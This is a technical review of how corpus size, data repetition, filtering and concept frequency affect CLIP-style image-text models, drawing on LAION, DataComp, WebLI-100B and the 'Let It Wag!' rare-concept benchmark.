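At 3 billion samples seen, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B changed ImageNet accuracy by +0.24, −0.86 and −0.38 points for the three models. A run of that length covers LAION-2B about 1.3 times and LAION-400M about 7 times. Apparently a model still learns nearly as much from seeing a pair for the seventh time as from seeing a new one, so having nearly six times as many different pairs brought no benefit.

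ImageNet accuracy may understate the benefit, though. The average over 35 classification tasks rose by between 1.1 and 2.1 points in the same three comparisons. Some of those tasks give erratic results. On handwritten digits, for example, ViT-L/14 scored 55% after training on LAION-2B, while the much smaller ViT-B/32 scored 68%.

The smallest corpus has the opposite problem, because a run of 34 billion samples goes through its 80 million pairs about 425 times. Lengthening training from 13 to 34 billion samples on this corpus did not improve ViT-B/32 and added 0.87 points for ViT-L/14, which took some 70,000 extra GPU-hours. On LAION-2B, the same extension added 2.10 points for ViT-L/14. For MS-COCO image retrieval, longer training added little even on the middle corpus, LAION-400M (0.22 points of Recall@5, compared with 1.92 on LAION-2B).

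Cherti and colleagues call these effects bottlenecks. If a model trains on few unique pairs, extra training mostly repeats what it has already learned. If it trains only briefly, it doesn't get through a medium-sized corpus and so doesn't need a larger one. The benefit of a larger corpus therefore depends on how long the model trains. Moving ViT-L/14 from 80 million pairs to LAION-2B added 7.8 points on ImageNet at 3 billion samples seen, 9.1 at 13 billion and 10.4 at 34 billion.

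How long a model must train before a larger corpus helps also seems to depend on the training method. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) introduced FLIP, a version of CLIP training that reduces computation by hiding part of every image (half, in these runs). Its experiments used the same two LAION corpora and a similar large model at 12.8 billion samples seen. In the grid above, ViT-L/14 gained nothing on ImageNet from the larger corpus at that length, but the FLIP model improved from 74.3% to 75.8%, and its MS-COCO image-retrieval Recall@1 rose from 44.1% to 47.3%. The two FLIP runs were about equally accurate for the first half of training, and the larger corpus helped only later.

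Doubling the FLIP model's training length on 400 million pairs, instead of adding new pairs, slightly lowered its accuracy, to 73.9%. In both experiments, new pairs helped more than further repeats once a model had gone through a corpus dozens of times.

*An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) also reduced computation by processing fewer patches per image. Its ViT-H/14 model gained 1.3 points from the same switch to LAION-2B after only about 2.6 billion samples. It isn't clear why these models benefited from LAION-2B earlier than those in the grid.

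The evidence is mixed on whether larger models benefit more from a larger corpus. In the FLIP results, the larger corpus added 2.1 points for a huge model and 1.5 for a large one. But in the grid, at 34 billion samples seen, the smaller ViT-B/32 gained more from LAION-2B than ViT-L/14 did, even after allowing for the difference in batch size.

### Finer steps in corpus size

Three corpus sizes are too few to show where the curve bends. Gadre and colleagues drew corpora of six sizes from their unfiltered pool of web pairs and showed each model exactly 1.28 billion samples during training. The smaller corpora are random subsets of the largest, so their mix of concepts differs only by chance. Compute is also the same in every row.

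| Unique pairs | Passes through the corpus | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average retrieval score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 100 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 128 million | 10 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| 320 million | 4 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| 640 million | 2 | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| 960 million | 1.3 | 45.6 | 41.5 |
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 45.9 | 41.9 |

Between 12.8 and 128 million pairs, each doubling added almost 9 points on ImageNet. Each doubling added 1.6 points between 128 and 320 million pairs, and 0.6 points after that. Retrieval performance flattened in the same way. A model that saw a tenth of the pairs ten times each came within 3.3 points of one that saw every pair once.

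Repeating data reduced accuracy more in a smaller version of the experiment, with 128 million samples seen. Ten passes over 12.8 million pairs gave an accuracy of 10.7%, and one pass over 128 million gave 17.6%. That is a relative drop of about 40%, compared with only 7% in the larger version. One possible reason is that 12.8 million pairs include hardly any examples of many ImageNet categories, and repeating the other pairs can't make up for that.

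Counting pairs also overstates how varied a web corpus is, because the same picture often appears on many sites. Gadre and colleagues removed near-identical images from the pool of 128 million pairs, which left 85.9 million. ImageNet accuracy rose from 17.6% to 20.0%, with the number of samples seen during training unchanged. They kept whichever copy had the best-matching caption, so better captions may account for some of the improvement.

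Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024), in *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, ran a similar test on the English part of Google's WebLI. They drew ten subsets of between 10 million and 3.4 billion pairs and trained on each for 3.4 billion samples. Accuracy improved with corpus size up to about 400 million pairs and then hardly at all. The LAION grid levelled off at the same corpus size after a similar amount of training. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to their limited computing budget. The LAION results are consistent with that explanation, because LAION-2B helped all three models only in the longest runs.

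They also compared five sizes of image encoder. For retrieval, the smaller encoders stopped improving at smaller corpus sizes than the larger ones did. When they froze the encoders and trained a simple classifier on the image vectors, accuracy stopped rising at 25 million pairs with the smallest encoder but kept rising to about 400 million with the largest. This supports the idea that larger models can use more data.

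In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues trained on subsets of 10 to 400 million pairs for 2 to 32 passes. ImageNet accuracy kept rising with more passes over 400 million pairs, but not over 25 million. Retrieval barely improved after 8 passes, whereas accuracy on drawings and other unusual renditions of ImageNet categories was still rising between 16 and 32 passes, even with 25 million pairs.

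Randomly distorting training images can provide some of the benefit of a larger corpus. When Li and colleagues did this during 30 passes over 25 million pairs, the model did about as well as one trained on 50 million unaltered pairs. Distortion lowered accuracy in runs with a single pass, where there were no repeats to vary.

### Growing the corpus and the training run together

All these plateaus come from holding the number of training samples fixed. In practice, people who collect more data usually train for longer as well. *Aligning by Misaligning* (2025) reports results for ViT-B/32 models trained for five epochs on 100 million, 400 million or 1 billion LAION pairs, so the largest corpus also had ten times as much training as the smallest. Retrieval Recall@1 rose from 31.5% to 35.2% and then 38.9%, and the gain per doubling of the corpus increased from 1.9 points to 2.8. Longer training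 alone would have helped, so these results can't separate its effect from that of the new pairs. Two studies of the same source can therefore give opposite impressions of whether more data still helps, depending on whether training gets longer as the corpus grows.

In the same experiment, a modified training method reached 40.8% with 100 million pairs, higher than standard CLIP reached with ten times as many.

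Nezhurina and colleagues point out that the longest LAION runs repeat their data too often to be a good guide to what a larger corpus could do. They fitted their curves only to runs that went through the data fewer than three times. For ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp with little or no repetition, they predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 79.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Gadre and colleagues had trained a ViT-L/14 for that many samples by going through 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, and it scored 79.2%. If the prediction is right, replacing the repeats with more than 11 billion new pairs of the same kind would have raised that model's accuracy by about 0.4 points, which is roughly how much two runs with the same settings differ.

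## What is gained by going to 100 billion pairs?

To test what a much larger corpus adds, Wang and colleagues at Google collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the public web, ten times as many as in the original WebLI. They compared this corpus, WebLI-100B, with smaller samples drawn from it.

### The experiment

The researchers drew two smaller corpora at random, 1% and 10% of the full one, so all three should have the same mix of subjects and languages. They removed harmful images, personal information and copies of images used in more than 90 tests, but did not filter by quality or language. English accounts for about 35% of the web pages.

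ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 models were trained on each corpus with the same compute and tested at nine points over the 100 billion training samples.

The models use SigLIP's sigmoid loss in place of CLIP's softmax (the fractions in CLIP's loss). Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, give the formula as

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{z_{ij}(-t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right)$$

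where *z<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if image *i* and caption *j* belong together and −1 if they don't. Training adjusts the number *b* as well as *t*.

### Where accuracy levels off

Besides the usual tests, Wang and colleagues used three sets of photographs from around the world. Dollar Street shows household items in 63 countries, GeoDE shows everyday objects from six world regions, and a subset of Google Landmarks (GLDv2) shows 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

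The researchers also used two of these sets to test geolocation, or working out where a photograph was taken. This test is few-shot rather than zero-shot, because they trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of up to ten labelled photographs from each place. It does not use the text encoder, so it measures what the image encoder has learned about places.

The table gives ViT-H/14's accuracy, or Recall@1 for retrieval, in percent after 100 billion samples.

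| Test | 1B pairs | 10B | 100B | Gain, 1B to 10B | Gain, 10B to 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| MS-COCO text retrieval | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 6.6 | −0.5 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | 35.1 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Dollar Street geolocation (ten-shot) | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| GeoDE geolocation by country (ten-shot) | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
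| Dollar Street objects | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GeoDE objects | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 |

Performance on ImageNet and MS-COCO improved a lot when the corpus grew from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs, and hardly at all when it grew to 100 billion. On Dollar Street geolocation, only ViT-H improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase, as a log-linear trend would predict. ViT-L scored 36.4%, 35.9% and 41.7% on the three corpora, so all of its improvement came from the second increase.

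Repetition exaggerates some of the gains from 1 to 10 billion pairs. On the 1-billion-pair corpus, ViT-H's ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.0% after 33 billion samples to 70.4% after 100 billion, when the model had seen each pair 100 times.

Zero-shot accuracy on the international photographs improved less than geolocation accuracy, and the smaller models had mixed results. When the corpus grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, ViT-L's accuracy at naming Dollar Street objects fell by 0.9 points, and ViT-B's accuracy on GeoDE objects fell by 0.4 points. ViT-H's gain of 1.3 points on landmarks is about 20 of 1,542 photographs. ViT-H also improved little on Dollar Street photographs from the poorest households. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.1% for homes with a monthly income below $200, compared with a rise from 58.6% to 62.2% for incomes between $685 and $1,998.

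### Are the differences real?

Wang and colleagues compared the 10-billion and 100-billion corpora with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses by more than chance would explain. They found no sign of a consistent benefit on the standard tests (*p* = 0.9), but they did find one on the cultural tests, which use the international photographs (*p* = 0.002).

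The second figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The largest corpus did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, which cover six cultural tests at three model sizes. But these comparisons come from only three pairs of trained models, and several tests share the same photographs. If one model turned out well by chance, it could do better in several comparisons at once.

The intermediate results provide another check, because after 3 billion samples neither of the two larger corpora has started to repeat. The models trained on them have each seen 3 billion different pairs from the same source, so they should score about the same. A benefit from new pairs should appear only once the smaller corpus starts to repeat. The table shows how many points higher ViT-H scored with 100 billion pairs than with 10 billion.

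| Test | After 3B samples | 10B | 33B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Dollar Street geolocation | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Text retrieval in Telugu | −0.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

Telugu follows the expected pattern, but geolocation doesn't. With ViT-H, the full corpus already led the 10-billion corpus by 5.8 points before either had repeated a pair, and the lead never grew. With ViT-B, the lead also stayed roughly constant, at 3 to 4 points. Only ViT-L's lead grew, from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Chance could explain some of the early gap, since a classifier trained on ten photographs per place is likely to give noisy results, but the full corpus led early with all three models. Perhaps the 10-billion corpus differs from the full one in some unnoticed way. Either way, much of the study's best-known gain probably doesn't come from having more unique pairs.

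### Rare languages

The evidence from languages is more convincing. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the pages. If its share of the pairs is similar, the corpora of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs contain about 360,000, 3.6 million and 36 million Telugu pairs. ViT-H's Recall@1 for Telugu text retrieval was 3.6% when trained on the smallest corpus, 26.9% on the middle one and 34.7% on the largest.

Telugu is one of seven languages that Wang and colleagues class as low-resource, along with Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori and Swahili. Together they make up 0.8% of the pages. The researchers tested retrieval with Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs with human-written captions in 36 languages. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised ViT-H's average Recall@1 by 2.8 points in the low-resource languages (from 26.3% to 29.1%) and by 1.3 points in the others. The smaller models gained less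 in the low-resource languages, with 2.1 points for ViT-L and 1.1 for ViT-B.

Even 100 billion pairs can include too few examples of a rare language. Maori accounts for 0.001% of the pages, or perhaps a million pairs in the full corpus, and ViT-H found the right Maori caption less than 1% of the time.

An easier way to help these languages is to show the model their pairs more often. Wang and colleagues raised each low-resource language to 1% of the training samples and kept the other 93% in their original proportions. The table gives ViT-L's average Recall@1 in percent.

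| Corpus | Low-resource, original mix | Low-resource, rebalanced | Other languages, original mix | Other languages, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B pairs | 12.3 | 21.2 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| 10B pairs | 22.9 | 28.0 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| 100B pairs | 25.0 | 29.9 | 54.6 | 54.3 |

Rebalancing the 10-billion corpus helped the low-resource languages more than collecting ten times as many pairs did. It lowered ImageNet accuracy on that corpus only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.5%. Rebalancing has limits, though. With Maori at 1% of the samples, the model would see each of the roughly one million Maori pairs about 1,000 times, yet Recall@1 for Maori image retrieval reached only 3.8%.

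### What filters remove

Wang and colleagues made three English corpora of 5 billion pairs each to see what a similarity filter like LAION's does to a very large corpus. They selected the pairs for the first at random, for the second with OpenAI's CLIP model, and for the third with a classifier they had trained to recognise matching pairs. The table gives accuracy or Recall@1, in percent, for ViT-L models after 30 billion samples.

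| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| MS-COCO text retrieval | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street geolocation | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

The CLIP filter improved results on both standard tests but worsened them on both cultural tests. As training went from 1 billion to 30 billion samples, the filter's advantage on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, while its disadvantage on geolocation grew from 4.0 points to 10.3. In *Multimodal Data Foundation at Industry Scale*, a presentation on Meta's training data, Xu and Li similarly argue that filters help in the short term but become bottlenecks in the long term. Filtering isn't always harmful, though, since the classifier-filtered corpus gave the best results of the three for naming Dollar Street objects.

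Filtering a corpus to English affected ImageNet accuracy more than WebLI-100B's size did. ViT-L scored 75.7% with 5 billion random English pairs, but only 71.5% with all 100 billion multilingual pairs, even after more than three times as much training. On Dollar Street geolocation, the English-only model scored lower, at 27.5% compared with 41.7%.

Pouget and colleagues had found the same trade-off with smaller models. They trained three models on English data only and three on all languages, to measure chance variation. The English-only models averaged 70.4% on ImageNet, compared with 66.8% for the others. But the English-only models did worse on landmarks, in one case labeling the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. Training on all languages and then briefly on English largely avoided the trade-off.

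### Other explanations for the plateau

Scores on a test can stop improving simply because the model already does well on it. This probably happened on GeoDE objects, where ViT-H reached 95.1% accuracy with 10 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues address this possibility by listing tasks across the whole range of error rates, and they report only a weak correlation between a task's starting accuracy and its later gain.

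The best support for their reply comes from tasks that started with about the same error rate. With 10 billion pairs, ViT-H was wrong on 42.0% of MS-COCO text-retrieval queries and 42.2% of Japanese ones. Going to 100 billion pairs slightly raised the MS-COCO error and cut the Japanese error by 4.3 points. MS-COCO image retrieval improved by only 1.0 point, although its initial error of 60.3% left plenty of room for improvement. The FLIP model trained on LAION-2B reached 47.3% accuracy on that test, compared with 40.7% for ViT-H trained on 100 billion pairs.

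A better explanation is that unfiltered web data contain enough examples of what ImageNet and MS-COCO test well before 10 billion pairs, and that most of the pairs added after that are irrelevant to those tests. The curves Wang and colleagues fitted are consistent with this. With unlimited training, ViT-H's projected Recall@1 for MS-COCO text retrieval is 59.7% on the 10-billion corpus and 59.4% on the 100-billion corpus, while its Dollar Street geolocation score would rise from 43.6% to 47.5%.

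These limits are rough estimates. Across the standard tests, the fitted curves for the two larger corpora did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.09). One curve, for GeoDE geolocation by region with 1 billion pairs, has an exponent of 0.00, so it shows no improvement with training and its limit is meaningless.

The fitted limits also don't apply to CLIP models in general. ViT-H's fitted ImageNet limit on the largest corpus corresponds to an accuracy of 76.7%, which is below the 79.2% that a smaller ViT-L/14 reached with DataComp-1B. Wang and colleagues attribute their lower scores to multilingual data, minimal filtering and discarding half the input tokens to save computing. The plateau therefore shows the effect of adding more minimally filtered web pairs, and is only weak evidence about the effect of adding pairs chosen for the test.

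Training may also have been too short to show the full benefit. The models went through the 10-billion corpus only ten times, and in the LAION runs even more repeats did little harm. ViT-L's ImageNet advantage from the largest corpus grew from 0.2 points after 33 billion samples to 1.2 after 100 billion, and could well have kept growing with longer training.

Larger models might gain more too. Wang and colleagues stopped at ViT-H because of the cost. They argue that model size was not the bottleneck, because a model that was too small should have failed first on rare cultural concepts, and performance on those improved. But much of that improvement was in geolocation, where the cause is unclear, and performance on low-resource languages improved most with the largest model.

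Google has not released the corpus, so outsiders can't use it to settle these questions. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of Google's corpus on English tests as "mixed", and reports that its own ViT-H/14, trained on a different multilingual corpus, reached 81.3% on ImageNet.

Other developers have continued to use smaller corpora. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a Google model trained on the 10-billion-image WebLI, with 90% of the pairs from English pages. Mistral trained the model in *Clipstral* (2026) on a pool of about 7.6 billion pairs. It did better at multilingual retrieval than all the other open models of up to 4 billion parameters that it was compared with. But its text encoder started from an existing Mistral model, so it may not have needed image-text pairs to learn the languages themselves.

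## Does performance on a concept depend on how often it appears in the corpus?

When Google's researchers increased the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs, retrieval in Telugu improved far more than ImageNet accuracy, probably because the smaller corpus already had many examples of ImageNet classes, such as dogs and teapots, but few Telugu captions. By the same reasoning, CLIP models should do worse on a bird species or type of aircraft that rarely appears in the corpus. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by counting how often 4,029 concepts appear in several corpora and comparing the counts with how well CLIP models handle each concept.

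Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compared different concepts within the same corpus. They did not test whether adding pictures of warblers to a corpus and retraining the model made it better at warblers. The title of their earlier workshop paper, *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2024), suits that design. The full version's title uses "determines", which is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support by itself.

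### Counting concepts

The concepts come from 27 test sets. In the 17 classification sets, they are the category names, which include animals ("tench"), scenes ("abbey") and actions ("brushing teeth"). In the two retrieval sets and eight image-generation sets, they are the nouns in the captions or prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" gives "man" and "hat". The researchers dropped concepts that appear in fewer than five test examples.

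Counting the concepts in a corpus took three steps:

1. Software picked out the nouns in every caption, reduced them to their dictionary form (so that "dogs" counts as "dog"), and built an index of the captions that contain each word. For a concept of several words, the researchers kept the captions that contain all of them.
2. RAM++, an image-tagging model, estimated the probability that each image shows each concept. To help it with unusual names, the researchers gave it descriptions written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The one for the tench mentions a greenish or brownish body and a pair of barbels near the mouth. An image counted as a match if the probability reached 0.7.
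3. The researchers kept only the pairs that both searches had found. The number of these pairs is the concept's frequency.

Each search can catch the other's mistakes. For example, the caption "my dog on a hot day" contains both words of "hot dog", but RAM++ should not detect a hot dog in the image.

The researchers chose a strict cut-off of 0.7 because they would rather miss some correct images than count wrong ones. RAM++ tagged more images wrongly at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, but frequency and accuracy were still significantly correlated.

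Using one model to count another's training examples may bias the counts. RAM++ probably recognises a dog more reliably than a wren, so it may undercount the concepts that CLIP models also find difficult. That alone could produce a correlation between low counts and low accuracy. But Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend when they counted concepts only in the captions, without RAM++, so tagging errors can't be the whole explanation.

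### Accuracy at each frequency

The study covered ten CLIP models trained on four corpora: CC3M, CC12M, YFCC15M and LAION-400M. Some use a ResNet, an older type of network than the vision transformer, as their image encoder. RN50 and RN101 are ResNets with 50 and 101 layers.

The table shows average classification accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by how often they appear in the model's own corpus. The last column shows the average difference in accuracy per tenfold step in frequency. It is the difference between the 1–10 and 1,000–10,000 groups divided by three, because those groups are three tenfold steps apart.

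| Corpus and model | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Average gain per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, RN50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 10.1 |
| CC3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| CC12M, RN50 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 9.6 |
| CC12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC15M, RN50 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 6.8 |
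| YFCC15M, RN101 | 17.4 | 22.1 | 25.7 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 7.0 |
| YFCC15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

For all ten models, accuracy rises with each step up in frequency from the 1–10 group. Each tenfold increase in frequency goes with a gain of roughly 6 to 10 points, which is the log-linear trend the phrase "exponential data" refers to.

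The gains are only roughly equal, though, and a log-linear trend summarizes these numbers reasonably well but not exactly. For ViT-L/14, the three steps add 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points, so accuracy rises faster than such a trend would predict. The first step adds the least for nine of the ten models.

Models trained on LAION-400M start from a higher accuracy and have less error left to remove, so their smaller gains don't mean that they learn less from extra examples. Between the 1–10 group and the 1,000–10,000 group, error falls by 43% for LAION's ViT-L/14 and by 42% for CC12M's ViT-B/16, although the CC12M model gains far more points.

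For retrieval, the researchers used MS-COCO and Flickr30K and averaged the scores of the test examples that contain each concept. Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency, for both image and text retrieval. These results are less direct evidence about any single concept, because a photograph of a man in a hat counts towards both "man" and "hat", and the model may find it by recognising only one of them.

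Udandarao and colleagues averaged results over groups of concepts, discarded groups with very few members, and used a Pearson correlation to measure how closely each set of averages followed a straight line. The correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so a high correlation shows that frequency predicts the average accuracy of many concepts, but doesn't show that it predicts the accuracy of any particular one. For example, two birds with 500 pairs each could have very different scores.

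The trend held whether the researchers prompted the models with the bare category name, the name preceded by "A photo of a", or the 80 templates that OpenAI wrote for ImageNet. It also held in four models trained with SLIP or CyCLIP, two modified versions of CLIP training that other researchers designed to improve generalisation.

The study also included 24 image generators, such as versions of Stable Diffusion, all trained on a selection of LAION pairs. Software that rates how attractive a picture looks gave higher scores to pictures of more frequent concepts. Existing human ratings did not follow the trend consistently, so the researchers ran a small test. Six volunteers judged whether Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures looked like the person named, and portraits of people whose names appear more often in the captions scored higher.

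### What ten times as many examples buys

ViT-L/14 averages 62.4% on the group of concepts that includes those with 50 image-text pairs in LAION-400M. It averages 67.6% on the next group, which includes concepts with around 500 pairs, and 76.7% on the one after, which includes those with 5,000. Going from 50 to 500 pairs is therefore associated with a gain of 5.2 points, or about 1.2 points per 100 extra pairs. Going from 500 to 5,000 is associated with a gain of about 9 points, or 0.2 points per 100 extra pairs.

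Gaining ten points would take about 49 times as many examples of the concept at the average rate for this model, and about nine times as many at the rate for ViT-B/16 trained on CC12M. These figures assume that a concept given more examples would behave like the concepts that already have more, which the study did not test.

Accuracy on a concept also depends on more than the number of examples of it. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 pairs, which the table covers for all four corpora, models with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder score 27.5% when trained on CC3M, 38.7% on YFCC15M, 45.7% on CC12M and 61.3% on LAION-400M. The concepts in this group differ between corpora, but that probably makes LAION's lead more impressive, since a concept with 500 pairs out of 400 million is likely to be more obscure than one with 500 out of 3 million. The LAION model even scores higher on concepts with no matched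 pairs (51.8%) than the YFCC15M model does on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 (46.0%).

A likely reason is that a model also learns about wrens from other pairs. Photographs of other birds help the image encoder detect beaks and markings, and captions about birds help the text encoder relate the word "wren" to similar words. The claim that models need exponentially more data "on a concept" is therefore too strong. Within one corpus, concept frequency predicts which concepts a model classifies more accurately, but a larger or better corpus can raise accuracy on a concept without containing more examples of it.

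Replacing ViT-B/32 with the larger ViT-L/14 on LAION-400M also raised accuracy, by 12.5 points in the 1–10 group and 11.7 points in the 1,000–10,000 group, about as much as a hundredfold increase in frequency. Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question, but in these three models a larger encoder raised accuracy across the frequency range and left the slope almost unchanged.

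### The two ends of the line

The researchers left concepts with no matched pairs out of their main graphs because their search could easily have missed a few examples in a large corpus. The trend remained when they included these concepts. They also report significantly lower accuracy on them than on the rest. That is true for the three smaller corpora but not for LAION-400M, where ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 did slightly better on concepts with zero pairs than on those with 1 to 10.

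Perhaps the models can recognise some concepts without having seen any examples, which is what "zero-shot" used to mean. Alternatively, LAION-400M may contain examples that the strict search missed. If so, a count of 5 is hardly more reliable than a count of 0, and the lower end of LAION's trend line is uncertain.

Accuracy dips for concepts with more than 10,000 pairs in CC3M and CC12M. Udandarao and colleagues offer two explanations. Many very frequent words, such as "watch", "fly" and "bear", have several meanings. Others are broad. Photographs of a "dog" vary more than photographs of a Boston terrier, so accuracy depends heavily on which photographs the test includes. In support of this, accuracy varies more among very frequent concepts than among moderately frequent ones.

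Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers suggested them after seeing the dip and did not report whether the dip disappears without the ambiguous and broad words. Some of their other examples, such as "cucumber" and "lipstick", don't seem especially ambiguous or broad.

### Two attempts to rule out other causes

A concept with more pairs is also more likely to have some whose images look almost exactly like the test photographs. If those few pairs accounted for most of the accuracy, frequency would predict accuracy even if frequency itself were unimportant. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates. They removed the 50 million pairs whose images most resembled test images and examined a ViT-B/32 model trained on the other 150 million. Its performance fell sharply, but accuracy still rose with the logarithm of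 concept frequency.

The pruning was based only on similarity to ImageNet's test photographs, so close matches for the other 16 classification tests and the two retrieval tests could have stayed in the corpus. For ImageNet, the result is good evidence that near-copies don't produce the trend.

For the second check, the researchers used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million pairs of artificial images and captions. Its designers chose a different mix of concepts from the one found on the web. The trend appeared again, which suggests that it isn't caused by some peculiarity of web data.

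However, the synthetic pairs depend partly on the web. Image generators learn from web pairs, and the same study found that they tend to draw rare things badly, so a concept's rarity online could still affect the quality of its synthetic images. The model trained on the synthetic pairs was also weak, reaching 30.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.4% for the same kind of model trained on CC12M, which has less than half as many pairs.

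Neither check accounts for the possibility that rare concepts are harder to recognize regardless of their frequency. To identify a Kentucky warbler, a model has to distinguish it from dozens of similar birds, while few of the categories tested alongside an abbey look like one. Later studies have examined whether frequency itself causes the difference in performance.

### The long tail and mismatched captions

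The counts also show that more than two-thirds of the 4,029 concepts are very rare relative to the size of the corpus. This pattern, in which a few concepts are extremely common and most are rare, is called a long tail.

The tail is also similar across corpora. Concept frequencies in different corpora have correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the corpora had different sources and filters. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that web data contains much the same mix of concepts however people collect it, and that a more even mix requires deliberate rebalancing.

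That seems right for the broad pattern. But even when the correlation is high, individual concepts can differ greatly in frequency between corpora, especially rare ones. Their counts have little effect on the correlation unless all counts are first log-scaled. For example, the difference in mentions of "mangosteen" between CC3M and CC12M would barely change the correlation.

Balancing the data doesn't remove the long tail either. In the slides for their conference talk, Udandarao and colleagues report one even in MetaCLIP, which limits the number of pairs per query, and in the synthetic data. They give two reasons. Some concepts have several names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", so images of one object can count toward the limit for more than one query. Concepts also appear together, so collecting more photographs of woodpeckers also adds more images of trees.

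The researchers also used the image and caption counts to measure how often images and captions don't match. They called a pair misaligned if its image and caption shared none of the 4,029 concepts, then checked 200 random pairs from each corpus by hand.

| Corpus | Misaligned pairs, automatic count | Misaligned pairs, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 16.81% | 18.0% |
| CC12M | 17.25% | 14.5% |
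| YFCC15M | 36.48% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M | 5.31% | 7.0% |

The columns differ by one to four points, which is within sampling error for samples of 200, so the automatic count seems sound. YFCC15M has the worst rate because Flickr users often write about the occasion rather than what is in the picture. A photograph of a beach titled "last day with the cousins", for example, would teach a CLIP model little about beaches. LAION-400M's rate is low, as expected from its similarity filter.

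A caption that shares a single concept with its image counts as aligned, even if it omits everything else. The percentages therefore cover only the worst pairs and don't measure how well the other captions describe their images. On this measure, the captions in more than 5 million of YFCC15M's 15 million pairs share no concept with their images. Such mismatches help explain why the size of a corpus is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it.

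### A test made of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a classification test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. They include Cassin's finch, the Airbus A310, eggnog and the letter opener. Half the concepts have fewer than 98 matched pairs, or less than one in 4 million.

The photographs came from Flickr and two search engines. To reduce the chance that models had seen them in training, the researchers used only images from after January 2023. They removed outliers and duplicates, checked the rest by hand, and evened out the number of photographs per category. The public copy of the test, Bethgelab's *Let-It-Wag*, has about 131,000 images.

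"Ladle" and "lakeshore" are odd choices for the list, since neither is an obscure thing to photograph. Their counts may be low partly because the search missed some images. The researchers say they excluded concepts with a count of zero, but three on the list, including the red-necked grebe, have a count of zero in their own statistics.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. The paper describes the gap as up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps between 11.5 and 36.8 points, with 26 models more than 20 points behind. Some of the gap is probably because the categories are hard to tell apart rather than because they are rare, since the list includes many similar birds and aircraft. A fairer test would compare rare birds with common birds.

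The abstract also goes too far in calling the results poor "across the board." The best model, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data, got 71.9% of the photographs right, which is higher than the 68.3% that OpenAI's original ViT-B/16 got on ImageNet.

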